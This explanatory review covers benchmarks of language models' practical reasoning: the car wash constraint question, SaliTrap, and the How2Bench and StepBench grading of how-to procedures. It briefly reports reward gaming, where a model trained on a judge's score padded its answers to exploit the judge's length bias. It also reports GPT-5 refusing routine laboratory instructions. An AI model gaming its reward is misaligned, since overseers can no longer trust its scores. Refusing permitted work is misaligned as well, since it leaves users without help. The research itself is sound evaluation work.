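If every test item calls for caution, an instruction that makes a model more cautious everywhere will appear to work. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on CORE-100: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal down into steps or resources. The last resembles Jo's method. They tested each instruction on four models and compared selectivity with and without it, making twelve comparisons in all.

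The only statistically significant improvement came from breaking down the goal, which raised the selectivity of DeepSeek R1, already one of the most selective models, by 0.04. Six of the twelve estimates were negative. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable, made R1 perform worse. It applied absent constraints 31 percentage points more often, and its accuracy with the constraint present hardly changed.

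The instruction to list conditions had seemed more helpful on HOB than it did on CORE-100. It raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten tries by 9 points, but lowered the model's selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. Llama 4 Scout's overall HOB score rose by 6.6 points, but the gain came from prompts without the constraint. On prompts with the constraint, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

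GPT-5.4 chose correctly on 92% of the prompts with a constraint, but nearly all of its misses were on presence scenarios, where it was right only 47% of the time. Each of the three instructions raised its overall score by 0.4 points. If its other answers stayed the same, its presence score rose to about 50%, so the instructions did almost nothing to fix the car wash failure.

This doesn't refute Jo's result. Li and colleagues didn't test STAR, and they didn't test Sonnet 4.5 with added instructions. They also asked for the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand would have to choose before listing the conditions. Jo blamed this order for InterviewMate's wrong answers, and it may have weakened the instructions here too. The missing experiment would run Jo's prompt on both the car wash question and the gift card version, with the answer at the end.

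Grading needs the same care as prompting. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade replies and told it which constraint each scenario was about, even when the reply answered a version without that constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to that version as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 replies in the comparison correctly.

### Noticing the problem and going ahead anyway

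*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) looks at harder cases and uses the term "salience bias" for the tendency of conspicuous details to distract a model from what a task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each comes with prices, times and distances that invite a calculation. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not produce the plan.

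Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They kept requests that a model had failed and rewrote the others to hide the problem better. For this selection, they used four of the twelve models they later tested.

GLM-5.1 identified the problem but proceeded anyway on 44.0% of the requests. Jo had found something similar with Sonnet 4.5, where about a tenth of the wrong answers acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

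Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took replies of this kind from four models and asked the models about the bare facts, without the surrounding story. The models gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. This supports the conclusion for those replies, but the models had already noticed the problem in them, so they could be expected to know the facts. The experiment doesn't show whether models also knew the facts in the many cases where they never raised the problem.

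Wu and colleagues also report that a short instruction to check feasibility first greatly improved the scores of the two models they tried it on. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so the scores would also have risen if the instruction had made the models object to every request. A fair test would add requests that look just as odd but can be carried out.

### Whether the question is fair

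Some people think the car wash question is a trick. They argue that nobody would ask it unless walking were a real option, so it is sensible to assume the car is already at the car wash. The question doesn't say where the car is, and a model that must choose between walking and driving can't ask.

People don't all agree on the answer either. Opper had the survey company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more. Some who said "walk" may have assumed that the car was already at the car wash, and others may have tapped a button without thinking. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, about the same rate as the people surveyed.

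The human ratings in CORE-100 are a better reply to the objection, though not for the original question. Raters who were free to answer "depends" chose the cautious option in 96.5% of their ratings when the constraint applied. So people largely agree about these scenarios, at least after the selection, and models still missed more than a quarter of the presence constraints. But the car wash scenario seems to have failed the validation. Li and colleagues list its HOB label among the candidates they dropped after one rewrite. It is unclear from the list whether raters disagreed about the answer or the scenario failed another check, such as natural wording.

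Even for the original question, which is less clear than its proponents suggest, the objection doesn't explain most of the wrong answers. Saying that walking saves fuel makes no sense if the car is already at the car wash, because there would be no car at home to drive. When Jo told Sonnet 4.5 that the car was in the driveway, it still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 trials.

### Answers since the spring

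In a later, undated poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were still for walking. One of those 36 came from GLM-5, which had been right eight times out of ten in February. Li and colleagues collected the newest dated results in July 2026, so it is still unknown how the models released that autumn would answer.

A correct answer to the original wording would no longer prove much in any case. In another undated Opper poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose to drive and cited the "AI car wash test" in support, including the mistakes models typically make on it. The question and its answer may be in newer models' training data, or the models may find them through a web search. The gift card version offers some protection, since a model that has only memorised "drive" will get it wrong.

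## Written how-to instructions judged by whether they would work

Written instructions are harder to mark than the car wash question, which has only two possible answers. They can fail at any step, and two very different sets of instructions can both work. The surest check would be to carry them out, but as Chang and colleagues pointed out when they released How2Everything in February 2026, researchers can't have people get divorced or redo their wiring just to test the steps. The team instead collected a large set of procedures from the web and had a model judge each answer by comparing it with one of them.

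### From web pages to test items

Chang and colleagues began with 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials, sampled from 14 topics such as food, health, law and transport. GPT-4.1 did most of the processing, at a cost of about $5,700. There were five stages:

1. GPT-4.1 looked for an ordered set of steps on each page and wrote down the steps and their goal.
2. A simple program discarded procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, along with those that kept repeating the same phrases.
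3. GPT-4.1 removed procedures that depended on a particular person, company or product, involved clicking through a screen, consisted only of calculation, called for open-ended creative work, had steps that could come in any order, or made no sense.
4. GPT-4.1 made each goal more specific, cut optional steps, and listed the resources that the steps mention, such as tools, ingredients and documents.
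5. GPT-4.1 checked the result once more.

This left 351,162 procedures, one each from a little over a third of the pages. Chang and colleagues set aside 500 from each topic to form How2Bench, a 7,000-item test, and kept the rest for training.

The filters narrow what the test covers. It can't measure how well a model explains turning off notifications on a phone, for example, because the filters exclude tasks that involve a screen. When rewriting the instructions in the fourth stage, GPT-4.1 had to turn every prohibition into a positive action or delete it, and choose one option wherever a page gave alternatives. A warning not to add bleach to a kettle full of vinegar could be lost at this stage, and an answer without the warning would then match the reference.

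For each test item, the model receives the goal, the list of resources and the number of steps in the reference procedure. It must return exactly that many steps, each a single concise sentence with one main action. Three worked examples show the style. The shortest explains in three steps how to stop a door from slamming by stretching a rubber band across the latch. The model can't ask a question or add a note after the last step. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not ask for help this way, but they impose these limits so that answers from different models can be compared.

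### What counts as a critical failure

A critical failure is a fault bad enough to prevent the goal or to make the instructions unusable. The judge's instructions describe several kinds, with examples:

- contradicting the goal or the reference, such as adding a drying agent before heating a chemical mixture when it belongs at the end
- internal inconsistency, such as cutting a board into five equal pieces and then arranging them from largest to smallest
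- incoherence or severe vagueness, such as telling someone who is investigating an accident to "get the basic facts"
- a missing action, such as house-training a dog without ever praising it
- a confusing, counterproductive or repeated action, such as a lice treatment that ends by repeating the shampooing step

The judge should accept different wording, extra steps that do no harm, a change of order that doesn't affect the outcome, and an omission that another step implies. It lists every critical failure it finds and links each one to the steps concerned. How2Score, the scoring method, then reduces the list to a yes or no:

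Score(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ I[J(g, R, S\*, Ŝ) = no failure]

Here D is the set of test items, g the goal, R the resources, S\* the reference procedure and Ŝ the model's answer. J is the judge's verdict, and I equals 1 if the judge found no critical failure and 0 otherwise. The score is a validity rate, the share of a model's procedures in which the judge finds no critical failure, so an answer with one critical failure counts the same as an answer with six.

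Some of the judge's examples have little to do with whether the instructions would work. The second shampoo only takes a few extra minutes. In another example, a recipe for red lentil dhal fails because it uses only the hob when the goal called for an oven. This doesn't follow the request, but it still produces a meal. The recipe also fails for soaking the lentils for 30 minutes when the reference soaks them for eight hours, although red lentils simmered in a pot don't need soaking. So the validity rate also partly reflects whether the instructions follow the request and match the reference.

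### An apartment sale without the wait

The most instructive item is about selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The goal is to notify the co-owners and transfer ownership as the law requires. The resources are a notary, a notarial document, a letter with a list of contents, and a receipt. In the reference procedure, the seller prepares a notification with the terms of the sale, has a notary draw up the document, sends it to every co-owner, and gets a receipt from each. The seller then waits 30 days in case a co-owner wants to buy the share, and only then sells it to someone else.

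Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote five steps. The notary drafts the notification, and the seller posts it in a letter with a list of contents and keeps the receipt. The notary then prepares the sale agreement as a notarial document, and the seller signs it and finally collects the registered document and a final receipt. Each step is one tidy sentence, and all four resources appear. But no step includes a wait between posting and signing, so the seller could post the letter on Monday and sign the sale agreement on Tuesday. The judge marked this as a critical failure.

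Gemini's answer is compliant but incomplete because it leaves out the waiting period before the sale. The five-step limit didn't force this omission, since Gemini's answer used the fifth step for collecting paperwork. Claude Opus 4.5's answer said the notary should prepare the sale only after the "statutory waiting period" had expired. GPT-5's answer set a deadline for the co-owners and delayed the transfer until they had refused or the deadline had expired. Both of these answers passed, though neither said the period was 30 days.

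Another failed answer, a recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker, leaves out quantities rather than an action. In the reference, the nuts cook covered on high for 15 minutes and then uncovered on low for two to three hours. In the model's recipe, they cook on low until the glaze thickens, with no times and no mention of the lid. The recipe has the required eight steps, but four come after the nuts are taken out to cool, including one to check that they are dry and one to serve them.

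The fault with the glaze is also easier to notice. A cook can see that the glaze hasn't set and leave the pot on for longer. The sale appears to go through, so the seller may learn about the missed wait only when a co-owner contests it.

In a harmless variation from the appendix, the goal is to stamp images in a journaling Bible. The resources include a plastic sheet, which is in the reference only because a new stamp comes stuck to one. The instructions from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both use the sheet to shield neighbouring pages from ink. That step isn't in the reference, but it does no harm and may well help, and the judge passed both answers. The model that wrote the nut recipe also invented a use for its waxed paper. The reference has the cook pour the hot nuts onto racks or waxed paper, whereas the model's recipe lays the paper over them once they have cooled.

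These answers suggest why following the prompt's constraints does so little to prevent omissions. The resource list contains only objects, so a model can use everything on it without being reminded of a waiting period, a temperature or the position of a lid. Requiring a certain number of steps doesn't help much either, since a model can reach it by padding. Like the apartment sale, the kettle answer without a soak leaves out a period when the person does nothing.

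It is unclear how common this pattern is. In a small sample of failures, Chang and colleagues found mostly missing actions or quantities, wrong values, unsafe steps and contradictions, but they don't say how many of each.

### How well people and judges agree

Untrained readers often miss these failures. In early pilots with 300 annotations, many annotators either treated every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the answer read smoothly. Chang and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

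α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the pilots, α was 0.273. Chang and colleagues then improved the training, added examples of borderline cases, and set a qualification test. The three annotators who did best labeled 200 answers, and α rose to 0.593. Some of that rise must come from choosing better annotators, so it doesn't measure the effect of the training alone.

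Chang and colleagues also considered a stricter method from research on mathematical reasoning, where graders look for the first wrong step. When they required the annotators to agree on where the first failure was, α fell to 0.307. In Gemini's apartment sale, for example, the judge reported the missing wait as one failure and the premature signing as another, and it isn't obvious whether the first failure is the gap after the second step or the signature.

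GPT-5's verdicts matched the majority of the three annotators on 83.0% of the answers. When two annotators agreed, the third agreed with them 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the annotator. Because each GPT-5 run through the 7,000 items costs about $15, Chang and colleagues used 73,000 of its verdicts to train How2Judge, an open eight-billion-parameter model that matched the human majority 80.5% of the time. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition to other procedures and got similar results, with an α of 0.612 and 85.5% agreement for GPT-5.

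This is decent agreement for a task with so much room for opinion. But the annotators read the answers with the reference beside them, and nobody carried out the instructions. Chang and colleagues also kept procedures that need specialist knowledge out of the 200, though the benchmark covers law, health and industrial work. The figures show that trained readers and models apply the definition in much the same way, but not that the answers they pass would work.

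### The scores

GPT-5 had the highest validity rate of the main models, at 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. The open models were well behind, with 46.0% for Qwen3 32B, 35.3% for Qwen3 8B and 6.0% for a one-billion-parameter model from Ai2's Olmo family. All of these models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

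Longer procedures were harder. Within a topic, each extra step multiplied GPT-5's odds of passing by about 0.85. At that rate, five more steps would lower a 68% chance of passing to about 48%. Some of this drop comes from the difficulty of the task itself, and some comes from the model having to write more sentences, each of which could contain a mistake. The test can't separate the two because the reference determines both.

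It would be a mistake to conclude that 68% of GPT-5's instructions work. The absolute level depends heavily on the judge. Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode scored 38.5% with How2Judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 as judge and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. How2Judge's errors could also distort the gaps between models. On the 200 human-labelled answers, it passed 20.4% of those that people had failed, and 81.4% of those that people had passed. If these rates held everywhere, a model whose true validity rate by human standards was p would score

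0.814p + 0.204(1 − p) = 0.204 + 0.61p

GPT-5's 68% would then correspond to a true rate of 78%, and Qwen3 32B's 46% to one of 42%, so the real gap would be about 36 points rather than 22. But these error rates can't hold for every model, because a model that always failed would then score 20.4%, and the small Olmo model scored 6.0%. How2Judge evidently catches a larger share of failures when the answers are very bad. The true success rates are therefore unknown, but the ranking of the models is much more reliable. When Chang and colleagues rescored answers from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families with four different judges, the ranking didn't change.

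### Format settles early and validity keeps rising

The Olmo models allow a more direct comparison of compliance with correctness, because Ai2 has released saved versions from throughout their training. Chang and colleagues tested these versions and counted how often each one wrote the wrong number of steps. The results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 are typical of the larger models:

| Point in training | Wrong number of steps | Validity rate |
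|---|---|---|
| 7,000 updates | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| 33,000 updates | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| 131,000 updates | 2.2% | 21.5% |
| 394,000 updates | 1.4% | 25.2% |
| 656,000 updates | 0.6% | 32.3% |
| After a second stage of pretraining | 1.3% | 35.2% |
| After training as an assistant (Olmo 3.1) | 1.7% | 42.5% |

By 33,000 updates, the model almost always wrote the right number of steps, and its validity rate then tripled. Learning to count steps can't explain that rise, because there were hardly any miscounts left to correct. The finished seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 got the number of steps wrong in only 0.03% of its answers, but about 70% of all its answers had a critical failure.

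The number of steps is only one part of compliance, and the paper doesn't report how often models used all the resources. Chang and colleagues also tested whether further training improves the content of the answers or only their format. They applied the same training to versions of the smaller Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. The reinforcement learning stage, which rewards good answers, added 3.6 points to a version saved a tenth of the way through the first stage of pretraining and 20.3 points to one saved at the end of that stage. A weak model should be able to learn a format as well as a strong one, so the difference suggests that the gains depend on what the model already knows.

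The researchers' other check is harder to interpret. They reasoned that if training taught only the format, training on a single topic should help with every topic. Qwen3 8B, trained only on science, maths and technology, gained 9.4 points overall, nearly as much as the 10.1 it gained from training on all 14 topics. By that reasoning, the result suggests the model learned something general, such as format or style. But training only on food and dining suggests the opposite, since it added 8.1 points on food and only 1.9 on science.

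### Longer answers get better marks

In early experiments, Chang and colleagues found that making a procedure longer could raise its score even when they tried not to add information. They therefore ask for single concise sentences, but some of the effect remained. Among answers to comparable items, an answer that was longer by 10% of the reference's length had about 16% higher odds of passing.

The effect became much larger when they used the score as a training reward. Without any control on length, Qwen3 8B learned to write answers about one and a half times as long as the reference, and its score rose to 67.0%, almost level with GPT-5. Chang and colleagues then added a second reward for staying close to the reference's length. If r is the length of the answer divided by that of the reference, the answer earns the full reward when r is between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, the reward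 is

exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

An answer one and a half times as long as the reference gets only about 15% of this reward. With the reward, the model's answers stayed at the reference's length and its score rose to 48.6%.

Chang and colleagues interpret the 18-point difference as gaming, meaning that the model exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. The rewriting experiment supports this, but gaming probably doesn't explain the whole difference. An answer fails if it omits essential times and temperatures, such as how long to cook glazed nuts. Stating them takes words, so some of the longer answers may have been better. No people graded the answers, so the split between gaming and improvement is unknown.

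### Memorised pages and training on the score

The references come from public web pages, so a model might score well because it was trained on them. To test this, Chang and colleagues further trained two Olmo 3 models on text that included certain pages 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times, then tested the models on procedures from those pages. The smaller model's perplexity on the pages (lower means it predicts the text better) fell from 10.4 to 1.4, so it had nearly memorized them. Its validity rate rose only from 14.0% to 16.5%, and the larger model's rose from 33.3% to 37.9%.

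Seeing a page once raised the larger model's score by 6.0 points, and further exposures made almost no difference or lowered it slightly. Memorisation through repetition therefore explains little. But the pages come from a public collection of text for training language models, so many models may have the advantage of having seen them once.

Training on the score, with the length reward and a format check in place, improved three small models by 13.2, 10.1 and 10.6 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the gains were smaller, at 6.8 to 9.2 points. Average results on twelve other benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge, stayed level or rose slightly. By contrast, when Yoon and colleagues rewarded models for passing a program's checks, the answers got worse. A reward for the absence of critical failures at least concerns whether the instructions work. But every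 judge used the same references and the same definition, so a model that had only learned to resemble web tutorials could have scored well with all of them.

Training models to imitate the references directly worked less well, lowering the score of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant from 30.2% to 22.1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model one particular text for each goal, whereas any procedure that works can score well. The answers also became about a quarter shorter, so lost detail may partly explain the lower score.

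### When the reference is wrong or local

The judge's instructions describe the reference as "guaranteed to achieve the goal" and tell the judge to rely as little as possible on outside knowledge, but the references come from web pages and may contain errors. GPT-4.1 approved 96.6% of them, which is weak evidence that they are correct because it had also extracted, filtered and rewritten them. Human annotators judged only 81.5% of the wikiHow procedures that GPT-4.1 had edited for StepBench to be correct. Other tests avoid the problem by using references written by experts.

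Judging some items hardly involves asking whether the reference works. One goal is to interpret a horoscope by dividing it into "decanates", and an answer can only be valid by resembling the source. The goal for the lice treatment specifies tea tree oil and cider vinegar, so the judge checks that the person applies the mixture properly and has no reason to consider whether it kills lice.

The apartment sale has a different problem because its goal doesn't name a country. Some countries give co-owners a fixed period in which to buy the share first and others give them no such right, so the reference's 30-day wait can't be correct everywhere. A seller who followed it in the wrong country might wait unnecessarily or, worse, not wait long enough. The best reply to a real user would probably begin by asking where the apartment is, but the test doesn't allow that.

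Even so, Gemini's omission looks like a real failure. The goal mentions a legal requirement to notify the co-owners, and a notice has little point if the seller can complete the sale before anyone replies. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 inferred a waiting period from the same goal. Neither gave a number of days, which is sensible when the country is unknown. The judge was right to accept this, but a stricter one might have failed both answers for not mentioning 30 days.

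Research in other settings suggests that model judges can err by trusting a reference too much or too little. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested whether judges could check the values that a model passes to software tools. Replacing a correct value in the reference with a wrong one cut the judges' acceptance of correct answers by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges of factual answers often disregarded a reference that conflicted with what they already knew. In How2Bench, too much trust would lead judges to fail good answers whenever the web page was wrong, and too little would make the verdict depend on the judge's own beliefs about slow cookers or property law.

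Even a correct reference can mislead a judge. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. The paper tested the second case on summaries of news articles, where the reference led the judge to object to correct sentences. Most everyday goals allow many good procedures. Chang and colleagues reduce the problem by making the goals very specific and listing the resources, but the verdict on the soaked lentils suggests that it remains.

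### Whether short steps cause omissions

The demand for brevity may cause some of the incomplete answers. It doesn't explain the one about the nuts, since "Cover and cook on high for 15 minutes" is a short sentence with one main action, and the model had four steps to spare. A laboratory item about copying a ring of DNA is less fair. The second of the four steps in its reference answer is a whole heating programme, with a long series of temperatures and times. That step breaks the rule the model has to follow, and a model that kept to one concise sentence could hardly include all of it.

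The verdicts on this item were also inconsistent. Opus 4.5 passed with the instruction to use "appropriate cycling conditions", while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed for vagueness after recommending a programme "optimized for" the task. A reader could not set the machine from either phrase, and the judge's instructions list "appropriate value" as an example of wording that should fail. GPT-5 declined to give laboratory instructions and also failed, so its validity rate reflects refusals as well as gaps in knowledge.

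Other evidence on brevity is mixed. In *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a model used as a judge marked 22.9% of answers written under a length limit as missing requested information, against 12.6% of ordinary answers. But its ratings agreed poorly with people's, and people who checked 24 of the length-limited answers found none incomplete. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that asking for simple words and short sentences made a Llama model's answers 33% worse and a Qwen model's 50% worse, but it treats these figures as upper bounds because other factors may have contributed.

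StepBench does not set a number of steps or supply a resource list. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a validity rate of 92.1% on it, far above any result in How2Bench. The looser format may explain little of this difference, because the model is newer and the procedures are different and mostly shorter. Running one model on the How2Bench goals with and without the set number of steps and resource list, and having people grade both sets of answers, would show how many of the omissions come from the test's format.

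## Finding missing, wrong and misplaced steps

A validity rate measures how often a model's own instructions fail, but not whether the model could find a gap in someone else's instructions or sort out steps that are in the wrong order. Rahmani and colleagues built StepBench, which came out in October 2026, to measure these abilities separately. They turned each of 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles, into five short tests. Models also had to write the whole procedure from its goal alone, so all six results concern the same tasks.

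The procedures are short, with a median of four steps, and cover 81 categories, including Android phones, garden pests and slime. wikiHow credits a subject expert as co-author on 96.1% of the 2,920 source articles, but its staff had physically tested the instructions in only 59. GPT-4.1 decided which articles described a real task, which steps to delete as unnecessary, and when to change the order of steps.

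### Five tests from one procedure

In each test, the model sees the goal and some version of the steps:

- last step: the final step is absent, and the model picks it from four options
- missing step: a marked gap can be anywhere in the list, and the model picks the step that fills it from four options
- wrong step: one step comes from a different procedure, and the model gives its number
- order: all the steps are there but shuffled, and the model restores the sequence
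- next step: the list breaks off partway, and the model writes the step that follows

A program can mark the first four because each has one recorded answer. A model judge marks the next step and the whole plan, looking for critical failures as in How2Bench. For the next step, Rahmani and colleagues replace the original step in the reference procedure with the tested model's sentence, so any fault the judge finds should come from that sentence.

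The difficulty of the multiple-choice tests depends on the false options. To choose them, the researchers converted every step in the collection into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. One false option is the step from another task that most resembles the correct one, often the same action with a different amount or level of detail. Another comes from the same category and fits the procedure's general subject. The third is the best fit from a different category, which should be easy to reject. In the wrong-step test, the replacement always comes from the same category, so models can't spot it by a change of topic.

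A false option that closely resembles the correct step may also work. "Rinse thoroughly with cold water" could end many cleaning procedures equally well, but a model that chose it from the wrong article would be marked wrong. The paper's human checks cover the procedures and the judge, so it is unclear how many false options would work.

In other ways, the tests are easier than checking real instructions. The missing-step prompt shows the model where the gap is, and the wrong-step prompt states that a step is wrong. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model would notice a problem without being told there was one. As with the car wash question, a paired test would help. It would also give the model the unaltered procedure and allow it to answer that nothing was wrong.

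### Cake flour, Zoom and Linux

Three graded plans in the paper show what the judge treats as critical. All three are by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model.

The first goal is to make cake flour from all-purpose flour. In the reference, the cook measures a cup of flour, replaces two tablespoons of it with cornstarch, and sifts the mixture five times. In Llama's plan, the cook measures the flour, sifts it repeatedly until it is powdery, and stores it in an airtight container. The plan leaves out the cornstarch, so the cook still has all-purpose flour at the end. The judge marked this as a missing critical action. Like the apartment sale without the wait, the plan reads smoothly, and only someone who already knew about the cornstarch would notice the omission.

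The second goal is to blur the background in Zoom's mobile app. Llama's plan leads to the right menu, but then has the user choose or upload a background image. The judge failed the plan because it replaces the background instead of blurring it. That is a fair reading of the goal, but the mistake probably matters less than the missing cornstarch, because the reference has the user tap "Blur" after opening the same menu. Someone following Llama's plan would probably see that option.

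The third goal is to find out how long a Linux computer has been running. The reference command is "uptime -p", and Llama left out the "-p". This changes only how the computer displays the answer. The judge passed the plan, but a program checking for the exact command would have failed it.

### Similar plans, different abilities

Rahmani and colleagues tested 12 models, two of them in two settings each, which makes 14 configurations. The table gives the percentage of correct or valid answers for seven of them.

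| Model | Last step | Missing step | Wrong step | Exact order | Next step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A Reasoning | 67.9 | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.7 | 30.5 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Command A | 65.5 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 70.7 | 67.4 |
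| Qwen3 14B | 53.9 | 24.9 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | – | – | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered without first reasoning in text, most often wrote valid plans and put steps back in the right order. Gemini 3 Flash was better at choosing steps and spotting wrong ones. Newer models had appeared by the end of 2026, so the table doesn't show the best AI could do by then.

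As with How2Bench, how high the plans score depends on the judge, so 92.1% is not a success rate. StepBench's small judge agreed with the majority of human graders on 82.5% of 200 sampled plans.

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at writing one step than at writing a whole plan, although one step seems easier. The marking method may explain this. Suppose the list for making cake flour is missing the step after measuring the flour, and the model writes "Replace two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch." This is good advice, but the reference splits that action into two steps, so the next step would still say to add the cornstarch, and the judge could object to the repetition. This problem is less likely in a whole plan, where the model decides how much to put in each step.

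Cohere's Command A and Qwen3 14B produced valid plans at almost the same rate, 67.4% and 66.2%, and their ordering scores were only a point apart. But Command A found the missing step 59.1% of the time, while Qwen3 14B found it 24.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. These results give little reason to prefer either model for writing instructions but a strong reason to choose Command A for filling a known gap in a checklist, which someone comparing only validity rates would miss.

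The reason for Qwen3 14B's chance-level score is less clear. The model chose the correct last step 53.9% of the time, with the same kinds of false options and less context, so ignorance of the procedures probably doesn't explain the score. Part of the cause may be that the prompt asks for the "Step Index" of the missing step, which a model could take to mean the number of the option or the position of the gap. Several other small models also scored far lower on this test than on the last-step test, while the two strongest models scored about the same on both. If the small models misread the prompt, their low scores reflect trouble with the format more than trouble with procedures.

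Two versions of the smallest Qwen3 model spotted wrong steps about equally often, at 49.7% and 49.9%, but one wrote valid plans 11.2% of the time and the other 57.3%. The weaker planner still wrote an acceptable next step 64.1% of the time. Its low score for whole plans may come partly from formatting, because answers that a program can't read count as failures.

Reasoning in text doesn't improve every ability either. Command A Reasoning wrote valid plans 14.6 points more often than Command A, but found missing steps 15.2 points less often. These are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Qwen3 32B is a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning, its missing-step score rose by 13.2 points and its plan validity by only 1.9.

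### Why long procedures come out in the wrong order

The best score on the ordering test was lower than the best score on any other test, even though the model is given every step. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly ordered 86.8% of two-step procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Guessing would do far worse on the long procedures. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) calculates that, in a similar test, the chance of guessing the exact order is one in 120 for five steps and one in 40,320 for eight.

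A simple model accounts for most of the fall. An order matches the reference exactly only if every pair of neighbouring steps is the right way round. If a model gets each pair right with probability q, and the pairs are independent, it restores a procedure of n steps with probability

q^(n − 1)

A two-step procedure has only one pair, so q is 0.868. For nine steps, the formula gives 0.868^8, or 32%, very close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Each pair may therefore be no harder in a long procedure, and the model may only have more chances to differ from the reference.

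Some of those differences are harmless. In a recipe for baked custard, the cook can grease the dish before or after mixing the eggs, flour and milk, but the reference has to list one step first. A model that got every real dependency right, and chose at random when two steps could go in either order, would disagree with the reference on half of those exchangeable pairs. If about 26% of neighbouring pairs were exchangeable, this faultless model would score about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

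Recipes give a rough idea of how common exchangeable neighbouring steps are. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (Anika and Miah, 2025) used a Llama model to check twice whether each step depended on the one before in 5,000 recipes of six to eight steps. It kept the 1,740 recipes in which every step passed both checks. If the other 65% each had at least one exchangeable pair, then around 16% of all neighbouring pairs were exchangeable. At that rate, harmless swaps would explain a little over half of GPT-5.6 Sol's disagreements with the reference.

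This is only a rough estimate, because wikiHow covers much more than cooking and the Llama model was an unreliable filter. For example, the model's reasons for accepting a quinoa recipe as strictly ordered, given in the appendix to *Evaluating LLMs’ Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, mention soymilk and a blender, neither of which is in the recipe.

Real ordering mistakes do seem to remain after such filtering. On the strictly ordered recipes, GPT-4o mini put 73% of the steps in the correct position when there were six steps and 56% when there were eight. But counting positions exaggerates the disorder. If a model moves the first of seven steps to the end, all seven are in the wrong position, although 15 of the 21 possible pairs are still the right way round. Anika and Miah therefore also used Kendall's tau:

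τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Llama 3.1 8B put only 45% of the steps in the correct position but had a tau of 0.83, which means it put about 91% of the pairs of steps in the right order.

StepBench also gives partial credit, based on how many changes would turn the model's order into the reference. On this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol falls only from 86.8 to 76.6 between the shortest and longest procedures. Its long orders are therefore usually close to the reference, but the score doesn't measure whether the remaining differences matter. A single swap could mean greasing the dish early, which is harmless, or putting it in the oven before pouring in the batter, which ruins the custard.

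Formatting affects the ordering scores as well. The scoring program couldn't read 440 of Gemini 3 Flash's answers and marked them wrong. Among the answers it could read, Gemini's exact-order score was about 63%, level with GPT-5.6 Sol's, though the unreadable answers may have come from harder items.

### Steps to swap or skip

A model that helps someone in a kitchen or workshop needs to know which steps can change places, such as making the sauce while the oven heats. In *To Skip, to Swap or to Not Swap?*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of language models on whether steps in instructions from five domains were sequential, interchangeable or optional. Larger models trained on more data generally did better. But every family gave inconsistent answers about whether a pair of steps was interchangeable or had to stay in sequence, although a pair can't be both. A graph of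 procedural knowledge, which drew partly on visual information, was more consistent.

Earlier models tended to see dependence between steps where there was none. *CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4o could tell if one recipe step had to come before or after another. The model recognised only 19% of the cases where the order did not matter. This rose to 57% when it also explained its answer. Lal and colleagues suspect that models treat the order on the page as a sign of dependence.

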